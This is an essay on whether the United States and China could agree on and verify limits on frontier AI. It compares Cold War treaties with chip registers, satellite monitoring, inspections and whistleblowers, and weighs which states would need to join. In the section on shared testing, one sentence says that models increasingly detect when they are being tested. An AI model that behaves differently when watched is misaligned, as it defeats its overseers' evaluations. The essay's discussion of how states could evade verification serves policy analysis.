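In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Over the next two weeks John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev came close to nuclear war, and some of their messages took hours to arrive. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles, he told Kennedy that "we are of sound mind" and understood that a Soviet attack on the United States could not succeed. Jervis cites this as good reassurance because it gave Kennedy less reason to strike first.

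In Geneva on 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. It consisted of a pair of teleprinter links because written messages were less likely than a telephone call to cause misunderstanding. The agreement didn't limit any weapon, so accepting it didn't require either side to trust the other. The two leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967.

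A ban on nuclear tests was harder to agree on. Negotiators had been working on one since 1958 and disagreed mainly about underground explosions, which instruments of the time could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 Kennedy had reduced his demand to seven inspections a year, but Khrushchev, who suspected the inspectors would spy, would allow no more than three. The two sides left underground tests out of the ban and prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect an explosion with its own equipment. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963.

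The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. Testing moved underground, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A similar agreement on AI would cover what rivals can see from outside, such as publicly released models, but not secret training.

The missile crisis probably made these agreements easier, although it wasn't the only cause. People had proposed a direct line before 1962, and public alarm about fallout had been growing for years. But the crisis frightened both leaders at the same time and let each see the other step back, which in the terms of the worked example raised q and p together.

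A shock can also set back agreement. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed, along with hopes for an early test ban. States can also agree without a comparable crisis, as they did when they opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature in 1972. But Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons, and his military advisers saw little use for them. AI is much more valuable to both governments, so the 1972 convention is probably a poor guide.

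### Whether 2026 has changed the two governments' minds

The attack on Hugging Face was much less frightening than the Cuban missile crisis, because neither Trump nor Xi had to fear for his country. Trump has since continued to dismiss the danger, and his government's position at the UN has not changed.

Xi sounds more worried. In Shenzhen he called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But he had called for nearly the same thing in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, so the remark is weak evidence that the events of 2026 changed his view.

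Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see loss of control as more damaging. Much of their evidence, including Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety and the Bletchley Declaration, dates from 2023 and 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which is evidence against a steady trend in the United States.

The incidents do seem to have affected what the two governments are willing to do, since they have agreed on an incident channel and reached their understanding on military AI. Even a government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely could reasonably take both steps, because neither would slow its AI companies. Public statements are an imperfect guide to what leaders believe. If Trump were privately alarmed, he might still sound relaxed to avoid weakening his position with Xi. He would reveal more by accepting a limit on how American companies train their models,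 but so far neither he nor Xi has accepted such a limit for his own country.

Small accidents may even make leaders more confident. Rendall and colleagues argue that decades without nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence will always work, and a president could conclude from what happened in July 2026 that people can recover from whatever AI does. A worse accident might frighten both governments into an agreement, as the missile crisis did. But if a Chinese agent shut down American hospitals, Washington might well suspect an attack, and the talks could collapse, as the Paris summit did in 1960. Supporters of a limit don't want to wait for a bigger shock, because they fear it could be irreversible.

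## Whether compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

A government willing to stop racing if its rival does needs a way to verify that the rival has stopped. During the Cold War, the INF Treaty of 1987 provided for thorough verification, with American and Soviet inspectors counting each other's missiles and watching crews destroy them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while belonging to it.

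### Missile factories and secret laboratories

Under the INF Treaty, each country first gave the other a list of its medium- and shorter-range missiles and the places where it kept them. In the summer of 1988, inspectors visited those places to check the numbers. Over the next three years they watched the other side burn, crush or blow up the missiles. Either country could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. The inspectors named a site only after they had landed, and their hosts then had nine hours to get them there.

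The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, needed closer attention because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked almost the same. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory and checked every load leaving it that was big enough to contain an SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could not go wherever they liked. The United States had at first asked for the right to visit any suspicious site, but dropped the idea after its agencies considered what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate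 Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site checks and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before the convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme, which grew to 40 or 50 facilities. Some of these belonged to a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven plants were on standby and could together have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

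Western governments got their best evidence when the director of one of these facilities defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then raised the programme with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Soviet documents show that he knew about it. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992) reports that Russia admitted breaking the convention until March 1992 and agreed to let American inspectors in. But talks on access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and Leitenberg says three of them were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

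Without inspections, the United States also could not prove that it had no biological weapons programme. It had given up the weapons in 1969, but for more than a year afterwards American agencies used a double agent to persuade Moscow that a secret programme continued. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced Soviet decisions, but Moscow had no inspectors who could check the story.

A big data centre is as conspicuous as a missile factory, but a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions, much as a vaccine plant can resemble a biological weapons plant. Smuggled chips are also harder to catch than smuggled uranium because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, while chips give off none.

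### Warnings, tests and red lines

An agreement to warn of accidents leaves little to check. The channel between the United States and China was not yet working in mid-November 2026, and the two sides were relying mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Once it works, they could test it with drills. If an AI agent broke into a network by accident, they could compare the time of the warning with the network's logs.

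Harack, Trager and colleagues, a large group of researchers led from Oxford, give the fullest assessment of what states could check in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They judge that states can already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, within political limits. They don't think states can yet verify a joint system for detecting emergencies inside data centres, and answer "maybe" on whether states could do so after five years of serious work.

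Shared testing requires more evidence. Suppose a Chinese institute wants to know whether an American company ran the agreed biological weapons tests on the model it released. The company could have tested a safer version. To rule this out, the company can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which changes if anyone alters a single number, and hand it over at the time of the test. Inspectors can later compare it with the fingerprint of the model that customers use. Some AI chips also support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on a model without either seeing the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (MIRI, 2024) that today's chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

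Testing the right model can still give a misleading result, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Testing released models also reveals nothing about a stronger model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

American companies have promised to let outsiders check some of this. The six that signed Trump's accord in September agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Beijing has no say in choosing the auditors, so their reports would hardly satisfy it. But a company used to outside auditors may find it easier to accept foreign ones later.

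Red lines on weapons are the hardest to check. Few armies would let a rival read a drone's software, and even if an inspector could establish that the drone waits for an officer's approval, the army could change the software the next day. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI weapons as "very limited" now and still "limited" after five years of effort. A ban on models that help design viruses would be easier to check, provided the models run in data centres, because inspectors could use the same methods as for shared testing.

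### How inspectors could look for forbidden training

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, first set out in detail how a government could show that it was keeping to a limit on AI training. In his scheme, each AI chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. Developers would record how they trained each model, and inspectors would check these records against the fingerprints. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could collect thousands of them unnoticed.

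Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors read the fingerprints on 100 randomly chosen chips, the probability that they miss the run is 0.968^100, or about 4 percent. If the run uses only 3,600 chips, that probability rises to about 70 percent, and inspectors would have to examine about 830 chips to reduce it to 5 percent. These estimates assume that the chips' own records are accurate and that the register is complete.

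Researchers have since focused on those two assumptions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into checking what declared chips are doing and ensuring that there is no large group of undeclared chips.

A register of chips would be the equivalent of the INF Treaty's lists. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes one in which each state reports the location and serial number of its advanced AI chips, and the location of the machines that make them. No international register exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has found the buildings that house only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and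 Barten estimate that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

Chips could also help to show where they are. A chip can respond to signals from servers in known places, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee approved a bill this year to require location tracking on exported American chips, and that a Senate version went into the annual defence bill. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that such export checks would be a useful trial for wider agreements. China may see these checks mainly as a better way to enforce the export controls it objects to.

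Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. About 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw 10 megawatts (MW) and need cooling towers that are unusual for such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. Electricity records also become less useful for finding data centres at about these sizes. A 2023 study estimated that the world had only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all.

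Inside a declared data centre, inspectors could check a developer's account of its work by repeating small parts of that work. They could take one of the copies of a model that developers save during training, rerun the next stretch of training with the declared code and data on a computer that both countries trust, and see whether they arrive at the next saved copy. They would then add up the work the developer had proved and compare it with what the chips could have done in the same time. Even if the owner of a data centre capable of 10^26 FLOP can account for 95 percent of its chips' time, the missing 5 percent is enough for a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

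Engineers have begun to build equipment for checking compliance. The hardware firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, says it is making a pilot system that intercepts the data passing through a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips and repeats the computation. It adds that Lucid Computing, a start-up, is letting a government-funded team attack its test racks and publish the results, including the failures. These are the builders' own descriptions, and a rack is much smaller than a data centre with tens of thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. Inspectors would get raw evidence of what the chips had done, but would still have to work out whether it was allowed.

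Human inspectors could start work before any of these devices are ready. They could count chips, install cameras and seal equipment, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. MIRI's draft would keep inspectors in declared data centres continuously. Scher and colleagues point out that American meat producers already work under a similar rule, since they may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. Inspectors could also restrict the cables that connect chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. These groups could answer users' questions but could not efficiently take part in training a very large model.

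An undeclared site has no inspectors, so other countries may depend on somebody who works there to report it, as they did with the Soviet laboratories. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes ready to use, but say their success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were. A government that received a tip would also need the right to investigate it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

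| Method | State at the end of 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Exist | Miss small sites and don't show what the chips are doing |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Exist, but no AI agreement uses them | Depend on who talks |
| On-site inspection | Exists for nuclear and chemical sites; proposed for AI | Needs the host's consent |
| International chip register | Proposed; researchers have traced most owners | Chips hidden before it starts |
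| Recording and rerunning training | Prototypes on single racks | Unproven at scale or against a determined state |
| New monitoring features inside chips | Proposed | Slow to introduce and hard for a rival to trust |

### What happens to a fixed limit

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP. To finish a run of that size in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 45 MW. Satellites would have a good chance of spotting a site that size, although Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide one if it tried.

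However, if the compute needed for a model of the same ability keeps falling threefold a year, and the chips stay the same, the numbers shrink quickly:

| Years after signing | Compute needed (FLOP) | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |

After two years, the model that the treaty was meant to prevent takes only a ninth of the permitted compute to train, so anyone may train it. A developer that uses the full allowance gets a model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP when the treaty began. The parties could lower the limit, but inspectors would then have to find 5 MW sites, which satellites may well miss. A developer could reach the lower limit with only about 900 chips by training for a year instead of 90 days.

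MIRI's draft guards against this with research restrictions and a much lower limit, but a 90-day training run at 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt. Satellites would probably miss a site that small, so the strictest treaty would rely almost entirely on the chip register, inspectors and informants. A looser limit is easier to police from outside but goes out of date sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that lowering the limit would weaken chip tracking much less than the search for hidden sites, because inspectors can follow each new chip from the factory. Existing chips are a bigger worry. About a million might remain unaccounted for, and although they are probably scattered among many owners, 3,600 chips would be less than half a percent of that total.

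Inspections also have to be frequent. The training run in the example takes only three months, so an inspector who visited once a year could easily arrive after the model was finished.

### What would stay out of sight

A model's weights are a file that can be copied without a factory. A register of training runs would not show that a government had stolen a powerful model or kept one it should have deleted. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Nobody can prove that every copy of a model has been erased, whereas INF inspectors could confirm that a missile had been destroyed by watching it burn.

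Developers are also learning to spread training over many places. Scher and Thiergart expect that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one large run, so inspectors might have to monitor much smaller data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that this will work almost as well as training in one place, and still think states could verify rules for data centres. That assumption makes their conclusion more convincing, but it implies a larger and more intrusive verification system than one covering only the biggest sites.

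Research is even harder to detect because it can require so few chips. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. To limit the damage, he suggests that inspectors could check declared training runs for undisclosed methods. Someone who secretly discovers a better training method will probably want to use it on a large cluster, and most large clusters will be monitored.

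Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, and automating AI research makes it worse. As long as the research needs experts, a secret project has to recruit them, and any of them may reveal it. A project in which AI systems do most of the research needs chips but hardly any people. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so a treaty that relied on whistleblowers would probably become less effective every year.

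Armed forces and intelligence agencies will want large numbers of AI chips too, and will not welcome foreign inspectors. If a treaty exempted their data centres, a state could use them to cheat. Harack and colleagues recommend building AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors could visit the data centres without seeing the equipment. They also want researchers to study whether inspectors could check and seal containers of chips before an army moved them to an undisclosed place. The United States refused to let Soviet inspectors roam freely in 1987, and it would probably be at least as reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into its intelligence agencies.

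### How long a system would take to build

Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them in, and whistleblower programmes need little preparation. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-proof monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expect the great majority of the other methods to need years of research.

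Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about devices outside the chip, such as recorders on network cables, which they think might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take several years to reach enough data centres. They would also be hard to trust, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and China would have reason to fear that an American monitoring circuit had other functions too. They believe states could verify rules on training and using AI in data centres "within a few years", using these recorders and a neutral data centre where neither side could see the other's secrets.

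Baker and colleagues give no date. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but warn that cheats will probably be able to get round the devices until researchers make substantial progress. All these estimates also depend on governments making a serious effort, and there is little sign of that. A year after the Oxford-led study appeared in July 2025, prototype builders were still working with a few racks.

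Two frightened governments could start an agreement with less certainty about each other's compliance. In the worked example of the race, a state that saw a 20 percent risk of catastrophe needed to be only about one-third confident that its rival would comply. Inspecting the largest data centres, watching for new ones by satellite and rewarding informants might provide that much confidence within months.

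American and Chinese researchers have begun to discuss verification together. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues from the United States, China and elsewhere. The paper argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two governments. Neither government has endorsed it. The United States and the Soviet Union tested verification methods together before they had settled their differences. In 1988 American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada, so that each side could see whether the other's instruments worked. Two years later their governments ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which they had signed in 1974. Washington and Beijing could try out their inspectors and recorders in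 the same way, at one commercial data centre in each country, without first agreeing on any limit.

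## Which states and companies would have to take part

Whether an agreement between the United States and China also needs the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Russia depends on what each could do from outside it. Even if the United States and China inspected each other's data centres, a developer could still rent chips in Abu Dhabi, and Russian spies could still steal a model that both countries had restricted access to.

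It helps to sort candidate states by whether they can build frontier AI now or soon after the leaders stop, whether they can block or undo an agreement (for example, by casting a veto or selling chips to a violator), and whether their consent makes others comply. States that can build frontier AI have to accept the limits themselves, but those that can only obstruct an agreement may just need a reason not to. Some countries that train no frontier models are worth recruiting early because others would have to follow them.

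| | Can it build frontier AI? | Can it block or undo an agreement? | Does its consent make others comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes, because most countries depend on its chips |
| China | Yes, some months behind | Yes | Perhaps, among developing countries |
| Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Not yet, though South Korea is trying | Yes, by supplying cheats | Yes, if they refuse chips to outsiders |
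| Britain | Partly, through Google DeepMind | Yes, with its UN veto | A little, through its testing institute |
| European Union | Not yet | Yes, by hosting developers | Yes, through its market |
| Gulf states | Not alone | Yes, by hosting developers | Hardly |
| India | Not yet | Yes, where decisions need consensus | Perhaps, among developing countries |
| Russia | Not yet | Yes, with its UN veto and its spies | Hardly |

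### The two countries that can build it

The United States received about 72 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China received less than 10 percent, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. The American share was between 60 and 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips, so its average chip was at most about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

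The two countries are much closer in models. The United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30, and in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead, according to The News International's *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows*. That percentage comes from a ranking in which people compare answers from two models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464. On the usual scale for such rankings, a gap of 39 points means that people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. These preferences are a poor measure of dangerous abilities. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July, was significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the latest American models.

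For anyone planning a limit, the American lead over China is better measured in time. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the lead at about six and a half months, Heffernan reports. It calculated that the Americans' roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute should give them a 13-month lead, but that Chinese developers recover about half of this by training on the output of American models. MIRI had already reached nearly the same estimate as the institute for how long China would need to catch up if the United States paused.

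No third country is close to the leading two. An Oxford study found AI data centres in only 33 countries, and chips suitable for training advanced models in 24, according to Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*. Whether the 22 countries with such chips besides the leading two need to take part depends largely on how strict the limit is and how long it has to last.

### The countries that supply the chips

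Hardly anyone can make advanced AI chips in large numbers without companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in the printing. Taiwan's TSMC uses both to manufacture nearly all the AI processors that Nvidia designs. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that sits beside each processor.

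If these suppliers and the United States joined an agreement, they could refuse new chips to any country that stayed out. Nuclear suppliers did something similar after India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven supplier countries began meeting the next year to agree on what they would not export without safeguards. One of them was France, which then refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A state that objects to an AI treaty might likewise agree to control its chip exports.

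The suppliers could help enforce a limit that the US government supported, but they could hardly impose one against its will. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so the US government has a say in where they are shipped.

The suppliers also have less left to withhold from China than from anyone else. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines there, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of their own, with working chips expected between 2028 and 2030. If they succeed, the threat of refusing chips will be much weaker. The suppliers could instead trade chips for inspections, but only with American consent.

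Most of these countries already work together on supply. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership covering everything from minerals to computing. Zee News' *Quad unveils new push on critical minerals, AI, energy security* reports that Quad foreign ministers from the United States, India, Japan and Australia called it "a pillar of our shared economic security agenda" in May. All four countries belong to Pax Silica, which has largely absorbed the Quad's own work on AI, according to ORF America's *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement*. Pax Silica's members could add a rule against supplying anyone who breaks a safety agreement. But they set up the partnership to reduce their dependence on China, so Beijing would probably see such a rule as another sanction unless China had helped to write it.

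Taiwan's legal status is also a problem, because Beijing regards it as a Chinese province and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. Diplomats have worked around this for nuclear inspections. Taiwan lost its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1971, but the agency's inspectors still check its nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States. Inspectors could count chips at TSMC's factories on similar terms.

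South Korea may become more than a supplier. President Lee Jae-myung wants it to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and in October 2025 Nvidia agreed to provide its government and companies with more than 260,000 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and all of them worked on one model, they could complete about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. This is unlikely because the chips are going to several owners. Still, South Korea's government will want something in return for giving up its ambition.

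### Britain, the European Union and the Gulf

Britain could regulate part of a leading developer because Google DeepMind, though owned by an American company, has its headquarters in London. Britain can also veto Security Council decisions. Its most useful contribution would probably be its AI Security Institute, whose staff have tested more frontier models than most governments have.

Europe's strength is its market, and the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover on developers of general-purpose models that break its rules. But the EU also wants to produce AI as well as buy it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that leadership in AI was "still up for grabs", and the Commission plans up to five sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Europe would be hard to persuade to accept a limit that kept it in its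 present position.

The Gulf states have money, energy and land. Developers plan to expand an AI campus in Abu Dhabi to 5 gigawatts, enough for more than 3 million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. For now the United States can block much of this development. In November 2025 it allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips each, and it could make compliance with an AI agreement a condition of future licences. A treaty without the United States could not rely on those licences, and a company escaping the limits at home might well move to the Gulf.

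### What Russia could do from outside

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly. In November 2025 he said Russia could not depend on foreign models and needed its own. The bank Sber and the internet company Yandex have built language models, but neither is near the frontier, and sanctions have made it hard for them to buy chips.

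Export restrictions have not made it impossible for Russia to obtain advanced AI chips. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 AI servers in five months. Servers of that type hold eight advanced chips each, for a total of almost 9,000. Together, these chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is far too little to train a frontier model today, but nearly thirty times the upper limit on training in MIRI's draft agreement. Russia is therefore almost irrelevant to a testing agreement among frontier developers, but a strict ban would have to cover it.

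Russia seems mainly to want other great powers to treat it as an equal and not restrict its weapons. It prefers to discuss AI at the UN, where it has a veto, and Putin offered more cooperation on AI governance when he met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. But in December 2023 Russia was one of four countries that voted against a General Assembly resolution to collect states' views on autonomous weapons, while 152 voted for it.

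A hotline for warnings between the United States and China would work without Russia. Rules on military AI would need Russian participation, because American generals are unlikely to accept a limit that Russia, with the world's largest nuclear arsenal, ignores. Russia's absence from a ban on superintelligence would be dangerous because its intelligence services could steal a model and run it on chips the country already has.

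Putin could also demand concessions over Ukraine or an end to sanctions in exchange for signing an agreement on AI, which could then fail because of an unrelated dispute. That is a good reason to begin without Russia on anything that does not require its participation.

### What India wants

By late 2025, India's government had arranged subsidised access to about 38,000 AI chips for its companies and researchers. If all were as fast as those in the South Korean example, they could perform a little over 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The chips are of mixed types and shared among many users, so India is not close to training a frontier model. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon have announced tens of billions of dollars of investment there, and few countries have as many engineers.

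At the Paris summit in February 2025, Narendra Modi said that governing AI was also about ensuring access for everyone, especially in the Global South. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* expects India to side with Washington on growth and technology at the G20 summit in Miami while pressing the case of developing countries. India is wary of new rules on weapons and joined Russia in voting against the 2023 resolution.

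India's nuclear history suggests what kind of AI agreement it would refuse. Under the NPT, only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear powers. India was not one of them, and it has never joined because it saw the treaty as permanently dividing countries that could have the bomb from those that could not. MIRI's draft would cap training at a level that American and Chinese companies have already passed, so India would probably see a similar division in it.

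India has accepted inspections when it got something in return. In 2008 nuclear suppliers agreed to sell it uranium and reactors after it promised to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to international inspectors, though it still did not sign the NPT. Offering India advanced chips for data centres that it opens to inspection would follow the same logic. India's absence would make little technical difference for the next year or two. The political damage would be greater, because other developing countries could point to India when they refused to take part.

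### Whether to wait for everyone

The governments that drafted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids all nuclear explosions, decided that India had to take part. Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to stop testing while India remained free to start. The treaty therefore enters into force only after 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. All 44 took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. India objected that others were trying to dictate to a sovereign state, and refused to sign.

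Thirty years after the CTBT opened for signature, nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify. India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has still had some influence, since only North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons in the quarter-century after 1998. But its inspectors may not visit a suspicious site until it is in force, and a limit on AI could hardly work without inspectors. If an AI treaty had a similar list of required states, any state on it could delay the treaty for all the others.

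The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries to enter into force, and it did so in 1970 without France or China, which both already had nuclear weapons. France promised to act as if it were a member. China called the treaty discriminatory, and American officials later concluded that China had helped Pakistan build a bomb. France and China both joined in 1992. Members could tolerate the delay because the treaty was still useful to them with a few hundred warheads outside it, whereas a single outsider could defeat a ban on superintelligence.

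The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also began small, with about two dozen governments signing on the first day. To take effect, it needed ratification by eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. Members then had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers.

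China and India hesitated to join the Montreal Protocol because substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were expensive. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs and promised to enlarge it if those two joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member now belongs. The protocol gave India money and ten extra years to comply, rather than the lasting second-class status it would have had under the nuclear treaties.

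An AI treaty could use both of the Montreal Protocol's methods, denying advanced chips to non-members and paying for poorer members' access to computing for medicine or farming. The Protocol's entry-into-force rule, which required ratification by states accounting for two-thirds of consumption, would need changing. If the threshold were two-thirds of new AI compute, the United States could meet it alone, and even a 90 percent threshold could be met without China. The drafters would do better to require ratification by the United States and China by name, as the NPT did with its founders, and by a set number of other states, including the chip suppliers.

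### Which companies count

Companies build nearly all frontier models, but they would not all have to sign an agreement between governments, because national law would bind them anyway. The most important developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in China. Companies' promises matter most where governments refuse to act. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, signed the Paris Call although the United States did not.

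American technology companies could stop a treaty by persuading 34 of the 100 US senators, which is enough to block one, and they have a great deal of money to spend on doing so. Heffernan reports a Goldman Sachs projection that five of them would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres for AI, against about $102 billion by four Chinese companies. A cap on training would reduce the value of that investment. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, came to support international controls in 1986 partly because it expected to sell the substitutes, but an AI developer barred from training a larger model has no obvious substitute to sell.

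A developer can also undo a limit by publishing a model's weights. Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open models, which is another reason limits agreed without China would be only partly effective.

The chip companies are more useful than the developers for making others comply. More than 95 percent of the world's AI chips come from American suppliers, according to Mreža, and Nvidia, TSMC and ASML know a good deal about where their products go. Governments would learn about a new competitor before it had trained any models if they required these three companies to report their sales to an international register.

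### Two, about ten or all

People who would begin with the United States and China assume that everyone else is years behind or would give in to pressure from both. Those who want about ten participants think chips are the bottleneck, so whoever controls the supply can hold outsiders back. Those who insist on including every country expect powerful AI to become cheap enough for almost anyone to build.

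All three may be right at different times. Suppose the members of an agreement stop at the level of their best model, while an outsider carries on with a fixed stock of chips. If the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling threefold a year, the outsider's delay depends on the largest training run it can manage:

| Outsider's largest training run, as a share of the members' | Years until it catches up |
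|---|---|
| One-third | 1.0 |
| One-tenth | 2.1 |
| One-hundredth | 4.2 |
| One-thousandth | 6.3 |

Progress would likely slow once the leading companies had stopped, which would make the delay longer. The delay would be shorter if the outsider bought more chips, and it would disappear if the outsider stole the model.

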